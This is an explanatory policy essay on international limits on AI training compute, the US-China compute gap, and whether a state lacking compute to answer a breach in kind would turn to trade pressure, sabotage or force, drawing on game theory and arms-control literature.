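# When a wronged state lacks the compute to answer an AI breach in kind

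## AI training limits and the ways to answer a breach

An AI training limit is an agreed ceiling on the amount of computation that anyone may use to train a single AI model. Researchers have proposed such ceilings as a way for rival powers, above all the United States and China, to hold back AI systems that they consider too dangerous to build yet. Any such agreement needs some answer to cheating, and between rivals the simplest is to do the same thing back. That works badly when the violator has far more computing hardware, because the weaker party cannot train an equally large model in reply. It must either accept the breach or respond with sanctions, cyber operations or military threats. Analysts disagree about whether this makes AI limits more likely to draw the weaker party into a wider conflict. No treaty has ever capped AI training, so the evidence comes from formal models, experiments,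 history and neighbouring fields such as trade law and arms control.

### Compute and FLOP

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it is in data centres full of specialised chips. An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them in small steps, using an enormous quantity of data, until the model performs well. Each adjustment requires arithmetic, and the size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

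The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^24, which is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second. Chips rarely reach their top speed in practice. At half that speed, one H100 would need about 64 years to perform 10^24 operations, and a thousand would need a little over three weeks. A ceiling on total FLOP therefore constrains the few companies and governments that own thousands of chips and hardly affects ordinary computer users.

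### What a limit could look like

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a draft treaty with the United States and China at its centre. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Their purpose is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The draft, from November 2025, sorts training runs by size:

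| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report, no approval |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors on site; monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |

Without the lower ceiling for existing models, a state that already owned a very large model could get around the limits by improving it instead of starting a new one. This matters because the industry had passed 10^24 FLOP before the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4×10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5×10^24. They compare the restriction to the 1922 Washington treaty on warships, which obliged naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. They also call their own numbers guesses that need more study. The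 draft allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Their draft limits training operations instead, which are easier to define and measure. Large runs are also hard to hide because they need thousands of expensive chips. The draft therefore bars anyone from keeping a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. A cluster of exactly that size, running at half speed, could finish a run of 10^22 operations in about two weeks but would take four years to reach 10^24.

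A fixed ceiling on training compute becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a training run at the ceiling would produce a model as capable as one that took nine times as much compute at the start. They would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, which is much harder to police than chips.

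The draft treaty defines any unauthorised training that breaks the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so both sides would find it hard to treat even a modest breach as a technicality. The draft also gives authority to a council whose founding members are the United States and China, and which acts only when its members agree. Neither country could expect the council to order a response against the other, so in practice the wronged state would have to respond itself, whatever enforcement clauses the treaty contained.

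### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have adopted nothing of this sort. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will did not exist. By 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to the United States, to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but none of these commitments limits training.

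The talks and the incident warnings came out of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and China's foreign ministry calls the same forum the AI Dialogue. It is not a negotiation over whether to build superintelligence in the draft treaty's sense. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, added that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

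The stated purpose of the incident channel is for each government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models, which doesn't cover raising a suspected breach by the other side. A government secretly training a banned model would have no reason to use it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reviewed the public statements on 17 November and found that neither side had said who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should follow an alert. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. A separate step from September may prove more useful in a crisis. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two sides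 agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that in the dialogue the two sides should compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes Trump at the summit as opposing "anything to control and stifle SI". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports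 that Xi called for the technology to remain under human control.

Trump and Xi did reach an understanding about weapons in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope is uncertain. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent referring once to "any military decisions" and later to a "major military operation". A promise about major operations alone would not cover smaller ones, perhaps including a good deal of cyber activity. Eight days later Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI and does not limit how large a model anyone may train.

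In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. China's disadvantage in compute is thus partly a result of American policy, and any training limit between the two countries would start from that disadvantage. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. As of early December 2026, they have announced no cap on training.

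### Breach, retaliation and escalation

Suppose two rival powers agreed on a cap. The leading state is the one with much more compute, the lagging state is the other, and the compute gap is the ratio between their amounts of compute. "Lagging" refers only to compute, since a state can be short of AI chips and still be powerful in trade, cyber operations or nuclear arms. China, for example, answered American tariffs in 2025 with export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need, and supplies to the United States and other countries fell.

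A breach is a training run that breaks the agreed limit, or preparation for one. A laboratory that carries out a 10^25 FLOP run when the limit is 10^24 commits a breach, and so does a government that secretly assembles the chips for such a run. A breach can also be open. Inspections and satellites help expose hidden runs, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent open ones.

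In-kind retaliation means answering a breach by exceeding the same limit. For example, if one state breaks a training limit by training a 10^25 FLOP model, the other trains one too. Arms control between equals can rely on this threat. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped their underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Both had larger warheads, so either could have answered an oversized test with one of its own. Each side could easily foresee this likely reply and knew that cheating would gain it little.

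Cross-domain retaliation means answering a breach by means other than AI training. The wronged state might stop selling a critical mineral to the cheat, hack the computers that control the offending data centre, or put its forces on alert. These replies can't be measured in the same unit as the breach. One 10^25 FLOP training run clearly matches another, but it is much harder to say how much of a mineral the state would have to withhold to match one. A reply that the wronged state considers measured can therefore look excessive to the other side.

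Escalation is a rise in the intensity of a dispute, often called vertical escalation, or its spread to new means, targets or places, often called horizontal escalation. The two can occur separately. If a state answers a 10^25 training run with a 10^26 run, the dispute becomes more intense but is still a contest over training. If it answers with a small tariff on fruit, the dispute spreads to trade but stays mild. A missile strike on a data centre would be both vertical and horizontal escalation.

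Cross-domain retaliation spreads a dispute by definition, so a state that lacks the compute to reply in kind must either tolerate the breach or widen the dispute. It is therefore easy to show that the compute gap pushes disputes into new domains. It is harder to establish how often a lagging state would reply at all, and how likely a mild reply in a new domain would be to lead to dangerous replies.

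### A breach on day 60

Suppose two rival powers have accepted a training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The lagging state's intelligence service then discovers that the leading state is 60 days into a banned 90-day training run.

Suppose the finished run would use 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling. About 26,000 H100s running at half their peak speed could do that in 90 days. The run would exceed the ceiling before the end of its first day, and by day 60 it would have used 67 times the permitted compute. Halting it then would not restore the earlier situation, because developers save copies of a model as they train it. The leading state would already have a partly trained model well beyond what the treaty allowed, and could resume training later.

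The lagging state has 30 days before the run finishes. Even if it had as many chips free and started an identical run that morning, it would finish on day 150, two months behind, and it has far fewer chips. If the lagging state were the one to cheat, the leading state could answer in kind more easily, by starting the same run on its larger stock of chips and quite possibly finishing first. Without that option, the lagging state can protest and wait, or it can act through trade, cyber operations or the threat of force. Some of those measures take far longer than 30 days to do any harm. The ones quick enough to stop the run in time, such as sabotage of the data centre or a credible threat to strike it, also carry the greatest risk of a violent reply.

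## Why a lagging state cannot answer by training a larger model itself

To match a breach, a state has to do about as much computation as the cheat did. With fewer chips this takes longer, and how much longer depends on the compute gap. Published estimates of the gap between the United States and China range from about 5:1 to about 14:1, and much of the spread comes from analysts counting different things.

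### How large the compute gap is

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026), who writes for the research organisation Forethought, puts the American advantage over China at about 9 to 1 for the countries as a whole. Between one leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart, it is only about 3.5 to 1.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has estimated the American and Chinese shares of AI compute in two ways, with quite different results. *Geopolitics of AI* counts chips by the country where they end up, using customs records and data on domestic production. It gives the United States 72% of AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) instead counts chips by owner. It estimates how many chips the main manufacturers had sold and divides them among buyers using company accounts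 and analysts' estimates. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total and five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70%, a ratio of about 14 to 1.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures chip ownership in H100-equivalents so that different makes of chip can be added together. A chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations a second as Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

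The ownership count leaves out smuggled chips, which explains a good part of the difference between 5% and 10%. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Google owned about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's total, so the total was near 20 million. Adding the median smuggling estimate would raise China's share to between 8% and 9% and lower the ratio to about 8 to 1, close to Parrack's figure.

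Epoch AI points out that the smuggling estimate covers only hardware that has physically reached China, so it excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. US export controls generally allowed such rentals as of April 2026, but rented chips would be a poor basis for answering an American breach because Washington could forbid the rentals.

A 2026 model of military strikes on data centres starts with a larger Chinese share of world compute, about 14%. This figure comes from comparing estimates of China's chip supply and demand with Epoch's data on worldwide sales. The model then lowers the share to 9% by the time of the strikes, assuming the United States will have partly closed off legal imports, smuggling and remote rental. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gets about 11% from Epoch's ownership data by measuring the chips' power consumption instead of their speed. Chinese-owned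 chips seem to do less arithmetic per watt, so measuring by power overstates how large an AI model China could train.

Most of these sources expect the gap to persist, and several expect it to grow. Epoch AI projects that Huawei, China's main producer of AI chips, will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026 and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. AI chips need very fast memory to keep them supplied with data, and Chinese factories make little of it. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and to get 9 times as much compute out of each gigabyte, giving it about 99 times as much compute overall. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

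Anthropic's *2028* (2026) also describes a widening gap and cites a study that puts it at roughly 11 to 1 if the United States tightens China's access to American compute. Anthropic builds AI models in the United States and campaigns for those restrictions, so it has an interest in the argument. The Europe 2031 forecast instead predicts a narrowing gap, with China's share rising to about 15% by 2031.

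National totals can mislead, though, because nobody trains a model on a whole country's chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* used an older estimate of five to one and still predicted that China would stay only three to six months behind. It argued that both countries spread their chips over many companies, so a government that pooled them could offset a smaller total. In its scenario, China has 15% of the world's compute and puts two-thirds of that into one national project, which would then hold 10% of the world total, compared with about 15% for Google.

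The later figures weaken this argument. If China has about 10% of world compute and pools two-thirds of it, the national project gets under 7%, while Google alone owns about 25%. Google uses much of its share for its own products and cloud customers, but a government willing to break a treaty could presumably pool chips too.

### What it would take to catch up

This example applies Parrack's ratio and some illustrative numbers to the earlier breach, discovered on day 60. The leading state has 9 units of compute and the lagging state has 1. The leading state uses 3 of its units on the banned run for 90 days, so the run takes 270 unit-days. The lagging state needs 270 days to do the same work if it uses its only unit for nothing else. If it starts on day 60, it finishes on day 330, eight months after the leading state.

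Suppose instead that the lagging state has found better algorithms, which let it train an equally capable model with half as much computation. It then needs 135 days and finishes on day 195, still three and a half months after the leading state. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes of gap. In every row, the leading state uses a third of its compute for the training run and finishes on day 90.

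| Compute gap | Lagging state finishes | With half the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | Day 210 | Day 135 |
| 7 to 1 | Day 270 | Day 165 |
| 9 to 1 | Day 330 | Day 195 |
| 11 to 1 | Day 390 | Day 225 |
| 14 to 1 | Day 480 | Day 270 |

These dates are optimistic. To meet them, the lagging state would have to run all the chips in the country as a single system from the first day. It would also have to switch off every other AI service in the country, including those its companies sell and its armed forces use. The leading state, meanwhile, would still have six of its nine units free for other work. Racing to match would leave little time for safety tests on a model that both sides had agreed was too dangerous to build.

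It is also generous to assume that better algorithms would halve the compute the lagging state needs for training. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a halving takes about seven and a half months. The lagging state would therefore need to have discovered the better algorithms well before the breach and kept them from its rival. Copying the leading state's model might be quicker than training one from scratch.

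Anthropic doubts that a state short of compute can make up the difference with better algorithms, because finding them requires experiments that also use compute. Parrack's estimates suggest that this is less of a handicap, since research speeds up less than proportionally with compute. A leading American laboratory's 3.5-to-1 compute advantage might make its research about 1.9 times as fast. If the same relation held between countries, nine times the compute would make research about three times as fast.

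Both states will also be buying chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, worldwide sales of new computing capacity double every nine months. A lagging state whose stock grew at that rate could finish around day 265 instead of day 330. But the leading state would be growing as well, and even without new chips, its three units could complete another two and a half runs of the original size between day 90 and day 330.

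How much of its compute the leading state commits matters as much as the ratio. If the leading state had used one unit instead of three, the lagging state could have done the same work in 90 days. For example, the 10^26 FLOP run described earlier needs about 26,000 H100s for 90 days. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a single Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents. If its chips ran at half their rated speed, the site could do that run in about a month, so China could start on day 60 and finish at about the same time as the United States.

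But an American breach could be much bigger. Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, has about fourteen times Horinger's capacity. It could complete a run of more than 4×10^27 FLOP in 90 days at half speed, and Horinger would need about three and a half years to match it. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which would cut that time to about two years.

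So in-kind retaliation is physically possible for China in some cases. It fails when the leading state makes the illegal training run too large for China to match, and a government that had decided to break the treaty would have good reason to make the run that large.

### When the limit binds only one side

In-kind retaliation can also fail because the lagging state has nothing to gain from it. The usual remedy when a treaty partner cheats is to stop complying too, but this benefits only a state that the treaty was holding back.

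Suppose the ceiling is 10^27 FLOP, and the largest run the lagging state could manage in 90 days is 3×10^26, about what Horinger could do at half speed. The lagging state joined because the treaty restrained its rival without limiting any run it could manage itself. Once the rival breaks the ceiling, the lagging state is free to train models of any size, but it will train the same ones as before. If the lagging state cheated instead, the leading state could leave the treaty and train a far larger model, which is a serious threat. The treaty therefore deters the lagging state from cheating much more than it deters the leading one.

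How lopsided this is depends on where the negotiators set the ceiling. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would bind China too, since training DeepSeek-R1 already took about four times that much compute. Without that limit, China could go back to training models it had given up, so its threat to do so has some value. A higher ceiling would interfere less with both countries' industries, but it would be more likely to restrain only the leading state.

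A low ceiling might also be easier for China to accept, because it would let China train models as large as anyone's. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will not agree to a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place. Equal training limits would still leave the two countries unequal in AI, because compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. In Parrack's example, the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If China uses half a unit for research and an American laboratory matches it, the United States has 8.5 units left to run its models and China has 0.5, a 17 to 1 American advantage.

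A lagging state may eventually be able to reach a ceiling that is beyond it today. If its largest possible run grew as fast as world chip sales, about 2.5 times a year, it would go from 3×10^26 to 10^27 FLOP in around sixteen months. After that, leaving the treaty would benefit the state somewhat. But Horinger's projected growth is slower, and even in early 2028 it could not reach 10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

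### The sums behind deterrence

Game theorists have a standard way to work out when the threat of retaliation will hold an agreement together. They treat the agreement as a game that two players repeat each period, with no known end. A player who cheats gains *g* once. From the next period on, the other player punishes, and the cheat loses *L* every period. People and governments usually care less about the future than the present, so game theorists multiply each future loss by a weight, *d*, for every period of delay. If *d* is 0.8, a loss of 10 in the next period counts as 8 today, and the same loss one period later counts as 6.4.

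Adding up the whole series of losses gives *L* × *d*/(1−*d*). The agreement holds if cheating brings in no more than that:

*g* ≤ *L* × *d*/(1−*d*)

The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for a real AI agreement. Suppose the leading state gains 6 from a breach and *d* is 0.8, so that *d*/(1−*d*) is 4. An equally strong rival can answer with a large training run of its own, which reduces the cheat's payoff by 4.5 per period. The total punishment is 18, three times the gain, so cheating leaves the leading state worse off. If the rival has only a ninth of the compute, and the harm it can do by training falls in proportion, that harm is 0.5 per period. The total punishment is then only 2, and the leading state comes out 4 ahead by cheating.

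To deter the breach, the lagging state has to bring the total up to 6 by adding at least 1 per period from another domain, such as trade. On these numbers, in-kind retaliation would be enough on its own if the compute gap were no more than 3 to 1, or if the gap were 9 to 1 but the leading state cared more about the future, with a *d* of about 0.92 or higher.

The slower the detection, the larger the punishment needed to deter cheating. If the lagging state discovers the breach one period late, every punishment arrives one period later and counts for a fifth less. The combined penalty of 1.5 per period would then be worth 4.8 instead of 6, and cheating would again be worthwhile. A leading state would be even harder to deter if it expected the banned model to bring it decisive power, because the gain would be enormous and it might expect to be strong enough afterwards to ignore any punishment.

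### Would the lagging state go through with it?

A threat deters only if the other side believes it, and punishment usually hurts the punisher too. A country that halts exports, for example, loses sales. So the model also has to show that, once a breach has occurred, the lagging state would do better by punishing it than by tolerating it.

Let the breach cost the lagging state 2 per period for as long as it goes on, and let punishing cost it a further 0.6. Let *p* be the chance in each period that the punishment brings the leading state back into compliance, at which point both costs stop. Suppose too that a breach that nobody punishes goes on for ever. These numbers are again illustrative. With *h* for the harm from the breach and *c* for the cost of punishing, the choices come to:

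| What the lagging state does | Formula for its total cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Puts up with the breach | *h*/(1−*d*) | 10 |
| Punishes, with *p* at 0.25 | (*c*+*h*)/(1−*d*(1−*p*)) | 6.5 |
| Punishes, with *p* at 0.05 | (*c*+*h*)/(1−*d*(1−*p*)) | 10.8 |

If the leading state has a one-in-four chance of giving way each period, punishing it is clearly worthwhile. If the chance is one in twenty, the lagging state does slightly better by doing nothing, and a leading state that knows this will not take the threat seriously. The break-even chance is quite low, at 7.5%, because in this example the breach harms the lagging state much more than carrying out the punishment does.

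The calculation assumes that a return to compliance would undo all the harm, which is doubtful when the leading state can keep a partly trained model. If it undid only half, the break-even chance of success would double to 15%. Punishing with a one-in-four chance of success would still be worthwhile, but only by a small margin (9 against 10).

Punishment that ends when the leading state gives way also deters less than permanent punishment. The earlier calculation assumed that the cheat would go on losing *L* indefinitely. If the penalty has a one-in-four chance of ending in each period, the cheat's total loss falls from 4 × *L* to 2 × *L*. To deter a gain of 6, the lagging state would then have to impose a loss of 3 per period instead of 1.5. Its own training can supply only 0.5 of that, so the other domain would have to supply 2.5 instead of 1. The lagging state would probably lose more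 than 0.6 by imposing a penalty that size. Before a breach, it therefore wants its rival to expect a long punishment, even though it would want a short one afterwards.

The wronged state might still punish a breach at a loss to protect its reputation, because letting one breach pass may invite another, from the same rival or from someone else. The model doesn't include this effect, or the possibility that the leading state retaliates, which could make the wronged state's losses from punishing much larger.

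### Linking AI to other issues

In issue linkage, a state makes its conduct on one issue depend on what another state does about a different one. *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Axelrod and Keohane, 1985) describes it as one way governments sustain cooperation when no higher authority can enforce their agreements. A bargain whose rewards or penalties are too weak to sustain it alone may survive within a larger relationship that both sides want to keep. In 1936, for example, the United States, Britain and France reached a currency agreement partly because all three were worried about Nazi Germany.

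The economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out when this kind of link adds enforcement power. They studied companies that compete in several markets and keep prices high by tacit agreement. If undercutting a rival in one market would start a price war in all of them, a company that decides to cheat will undercut in every market at once and collect all the gains. When the companies and the markets are identical, the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment grow in proportion, so the link adds no deterrence. Linking helps when the punishment in one market is more than enough to deter cheating there. The companies can then use the surplus to support a weaker agreement elsewhere.

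The same reasoning applies to an AI limit and a trade agreement. In the illustrative example, the leading state gains 6 by breaking the AI limit, and the lagging state's own training can impose a loss of only 2, so enforcement falls short by 4. Suppose the leading state could gain 2 by breaking the trade agreement, and that losing the agreement would cost it 1.5 per period, or 6 in total. The trade agreement then has 4 more enforcement power than it needs. If the lagging state announces that a violation of either agreement will end both, the leading state can gain at most 8 by cheating and would lose 8, which is just enough for the AI limit to hold.

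The trade penalty has to be 1.5 per period, not 1 as stated earlier, because part of it is already needed to deter cheating on the trade agreement.

Linking the AI and trade agreements makes a failure worse when one happens. Suppose new research raises the gain from an AI breach from 6 to 7. Without the link, the leading state would break the AI limit, but the trade agreement would survive because it is self-enforcing. With the link, the leading state would not break the AI limit alone, because it would gain 7 and lose 8. But if it broke both agreements, it would gain 9 and still lose only 8. Its best move is therefore to break both, so a dispute over one training run ends a trade agreement that would otherwise have lasted.

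A mistake could do the same damage. Training happens inside guarded buildings, so the lagging state may have to judge from satellite pictures, power use and intelligence reports whether its rival has cheated. If it wrongly decides that its rival cheated and carries out its threat, both countries lose a trade agreement that neither had broken. The leading state, knowing it kept to the AI limit, will see the punishment as an unprovoked attack on its trade.

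## Two predictions: the lagging state escalates, or it holds back

Analysts disagree about what a lagging state will do when it cannot match a breach. Some expect it to sabotage or even attack the offending project, because otherwise it would be at the mercy of a much stronger rival. Others expect it to hold back, because attacking a nuclear power's data centres is dangerous and the attacker could rarely be sure the attack was necessary. Both groups rely on theory, comparisons with nuclear weapons and their own judgment. Most of them are writing about a race without rules, and some of their arguments change when states have agreed on a limit.

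### Sabotage in place of a matching run

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make the best-known case that a threatened state will act. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that makes a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If a state loses control of superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it might develop weapons that leave its rivals defenceless, perhaps including ways to disable their nuclear forces. Either way, its rivals have reason to fear for their survival, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to disable the project.

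The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering an attack. Nuclear states deter an attack by threatening revenge, but under MAIM a state threatens to stop an AI project before anyone can finish it. That takes spies, hackers and perhaps missiles, but no training compute, so a state far behind in compute can still do it.

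Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as a ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, such as reading a developer's internal messages. The next is covert sabotage. Sixty days into the banned run described earlier, the lagging state's hackers might corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the run finishes late or produces a poor model. Training runs are unpredictable enough that the engineers might blame an ordinary bug. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant come next, followed by missile strikes on the same targets, though Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. The top rung is attacks on many data centres at once, or threats against things unrelated to AI.

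They also expect deterrence to come mainly from the threat, not from attacks. By their account, nothing can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long. A government that foresees sabotage has less reason to start. If they are right, a lagging state's readiness to escalate would produce a tense standoff with few attacks. They doubt that treaties would work without such a threat, because each side would suspect the other of cheating and carry on in secret. In their view, a training limit would hold only if the parties were willing to use force.

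### The preventive motive

Hendrycks and colleagues describe what political scientists call a preventive motive, the incentive to act now because you expect to be much weaker later. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why governments fight when war is wasteful and some bargain would leave both sides better off. Part of his answer was that a state whose power is growing cannot bind itself to keep today's bargain once it no longer has to. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that this inability to commit leads to war when the shift in power is large and fast.

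A made-up example shows why. Two states share benefits worth 100 in every period, and a benefit loses a fifth of its value for each period of delay, as in the earlier examples. A war would permanently destroy 20 of the 100, but by fighting now the lagging state could secure 30 per period, worth 150 in total. If it lets the leading state finish a powerful model, from the next period on it could secure only 5 by fighting, and the leading state would have no reason to leave it more than that. Even if the leading state gave it all 100 this period, waiting would be worth only 120 (100 now and 20 for all the later periods), so the lagging state does better by fighting. Both states would prefer a deal that gave the lagging state 31 every period to war, but the leading state would stop honoring it as soon as the model was ready.

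A smaller or slower loss makes a bargain possible. If the lagging state could still secure 15 per period later, waiting could be worth up to 160. If the amount it could secure fell from 30 by 5 each period until it reached 5, the leading state could make waiting worthwhile each period by giving up at most half of that period's benefits.

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added that states often gain power through deliberate investment. A state has little reason to invest if its rival can see the investment and attack in time. War is more likely when the investment is hard to observe, because one state may try it secretly and the other may attack on a mistaken suspicion. For a training limit, this suggests that a lagging state able to stop an open breach would seldom have to, and that suspected secret breaches are more dangerous.

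Threats might also produce a limit in the first place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scenario in which an American company, working with the US government, builds an AI that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and nobody else manages to steal the system. China fears that the Americans will use it to develop far more powerful AI very quickly, and threatens war unless they stop. To avoid a possibly nuclear conflict, the two governments sign a mostly one-directional agreement, under which China checks that American AI development is moving slowly. China has too little compute to need much monitoring itself. It might also receive older American models or a share of the economic gains.

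Scher and Thiergart call this story plausible but do not present it as their main prediction. The agreement in the story restrains only one side, so China could not answer an American breach in kind. It would have to either renew the threat of war that produced the agreement or leave the breach unanswered.

### Fear of retaliation

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that China would carry out such threats. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on American soil would be even more provocative. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

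Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, raised similar doubts soon after the MAIM paper appeared. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) questioned whether the threat was credible. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates the reason, which is that neither country can hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This objection is stronger against halting a country's whole AI industry than against halting one illegal run, since the run in the earlier example would fit in a single large data centre. But the leading state could restart the run from a saved copy elsewhere, so one successful strike might only delay it.

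Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a state can start with small disruptions that show its alarm and its willingness to go further, while leaving time to negotiate. Starting small makes the threat of a first step more credible. But their reply doesn't settle what happens if the leading state retaliates with something worse, which Wildeford and Delaney expect the lagging state to fear.

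Rehman and colleagues also argued that the threat of sabotage might not deter even if everyone believed it. A government loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that preparing for sabotage is expensive, and that a government that fortifies its data centres and refuses to negotiate will convince its rivals that harsher measures are justified.

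In the earlier deterrence example, the leading state gained 6 from a breach and lost only 2 through in-kind retaliation. If sabotage had a two-in-three chance of ruining the run before it paid off, the expected gain would fall to 2, no more than the loss, and the breach would no longer be worthwhile. With a one-in-three chance, the expected gain would be 4, and the leading state would go ahead. Sabotage can therefore deter without adding to the punishment, but it has to be fairly reliable.

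For the same reason, the two camps give a leading state opposite advice about protecting its data centres. Mazarr recommends that the United States harden and disperse its AI infrastructure, and that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends deterring attacks by making the AI sector more resilient. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify. Under a training limit, their worry about fortification seems the more serious one. Hardening would discourage the lagging state from attacking, but it would also make it safer for the leading state to breach the limit, and a heavily fortified new data centre might look like preparation for a breach.

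### Catching up, and nuclear insurance

A lagging state has much less reason to attack if it expects to catch up. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States be the first to build AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks. China could then copy the technology and perhaps put it to better use, so it would want to spy on American laboratories, and attacking them might be counterproductive. Wildeford and Delaney add that China could probably steal a finished model. Hendrycks and colleagues put the theft of models on the second rung of their escalation ladder, so stealing a model could either start an escalation or substitute for one.

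Hendrycks and Khoja think that hopes of catching up could be misplaced. They worry about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. This could turn a lead of a few months into one too large to close. Stealing a model might not help enough either, because a state with less compute can run fewer copies of it. How long such leads last is partly an empirical question, but a government might have to decide before it has the evidence.

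Fearon, whose work underlies the theory of preventive war, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that advanced AI gives nuclear powers little reason to start such a war. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons all at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. Even a perfect missile defence would not be enough, since a desperate state could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities. A nuclear-armed state would therefore remain very dangerous to invade, however good its rival's AI. In the example of the preventive motive, nuclear weapons would stop the lagging state's share from falling as low as 5. The two states could find a bargain as long as the lagging state could secure at least 12.5 per period.

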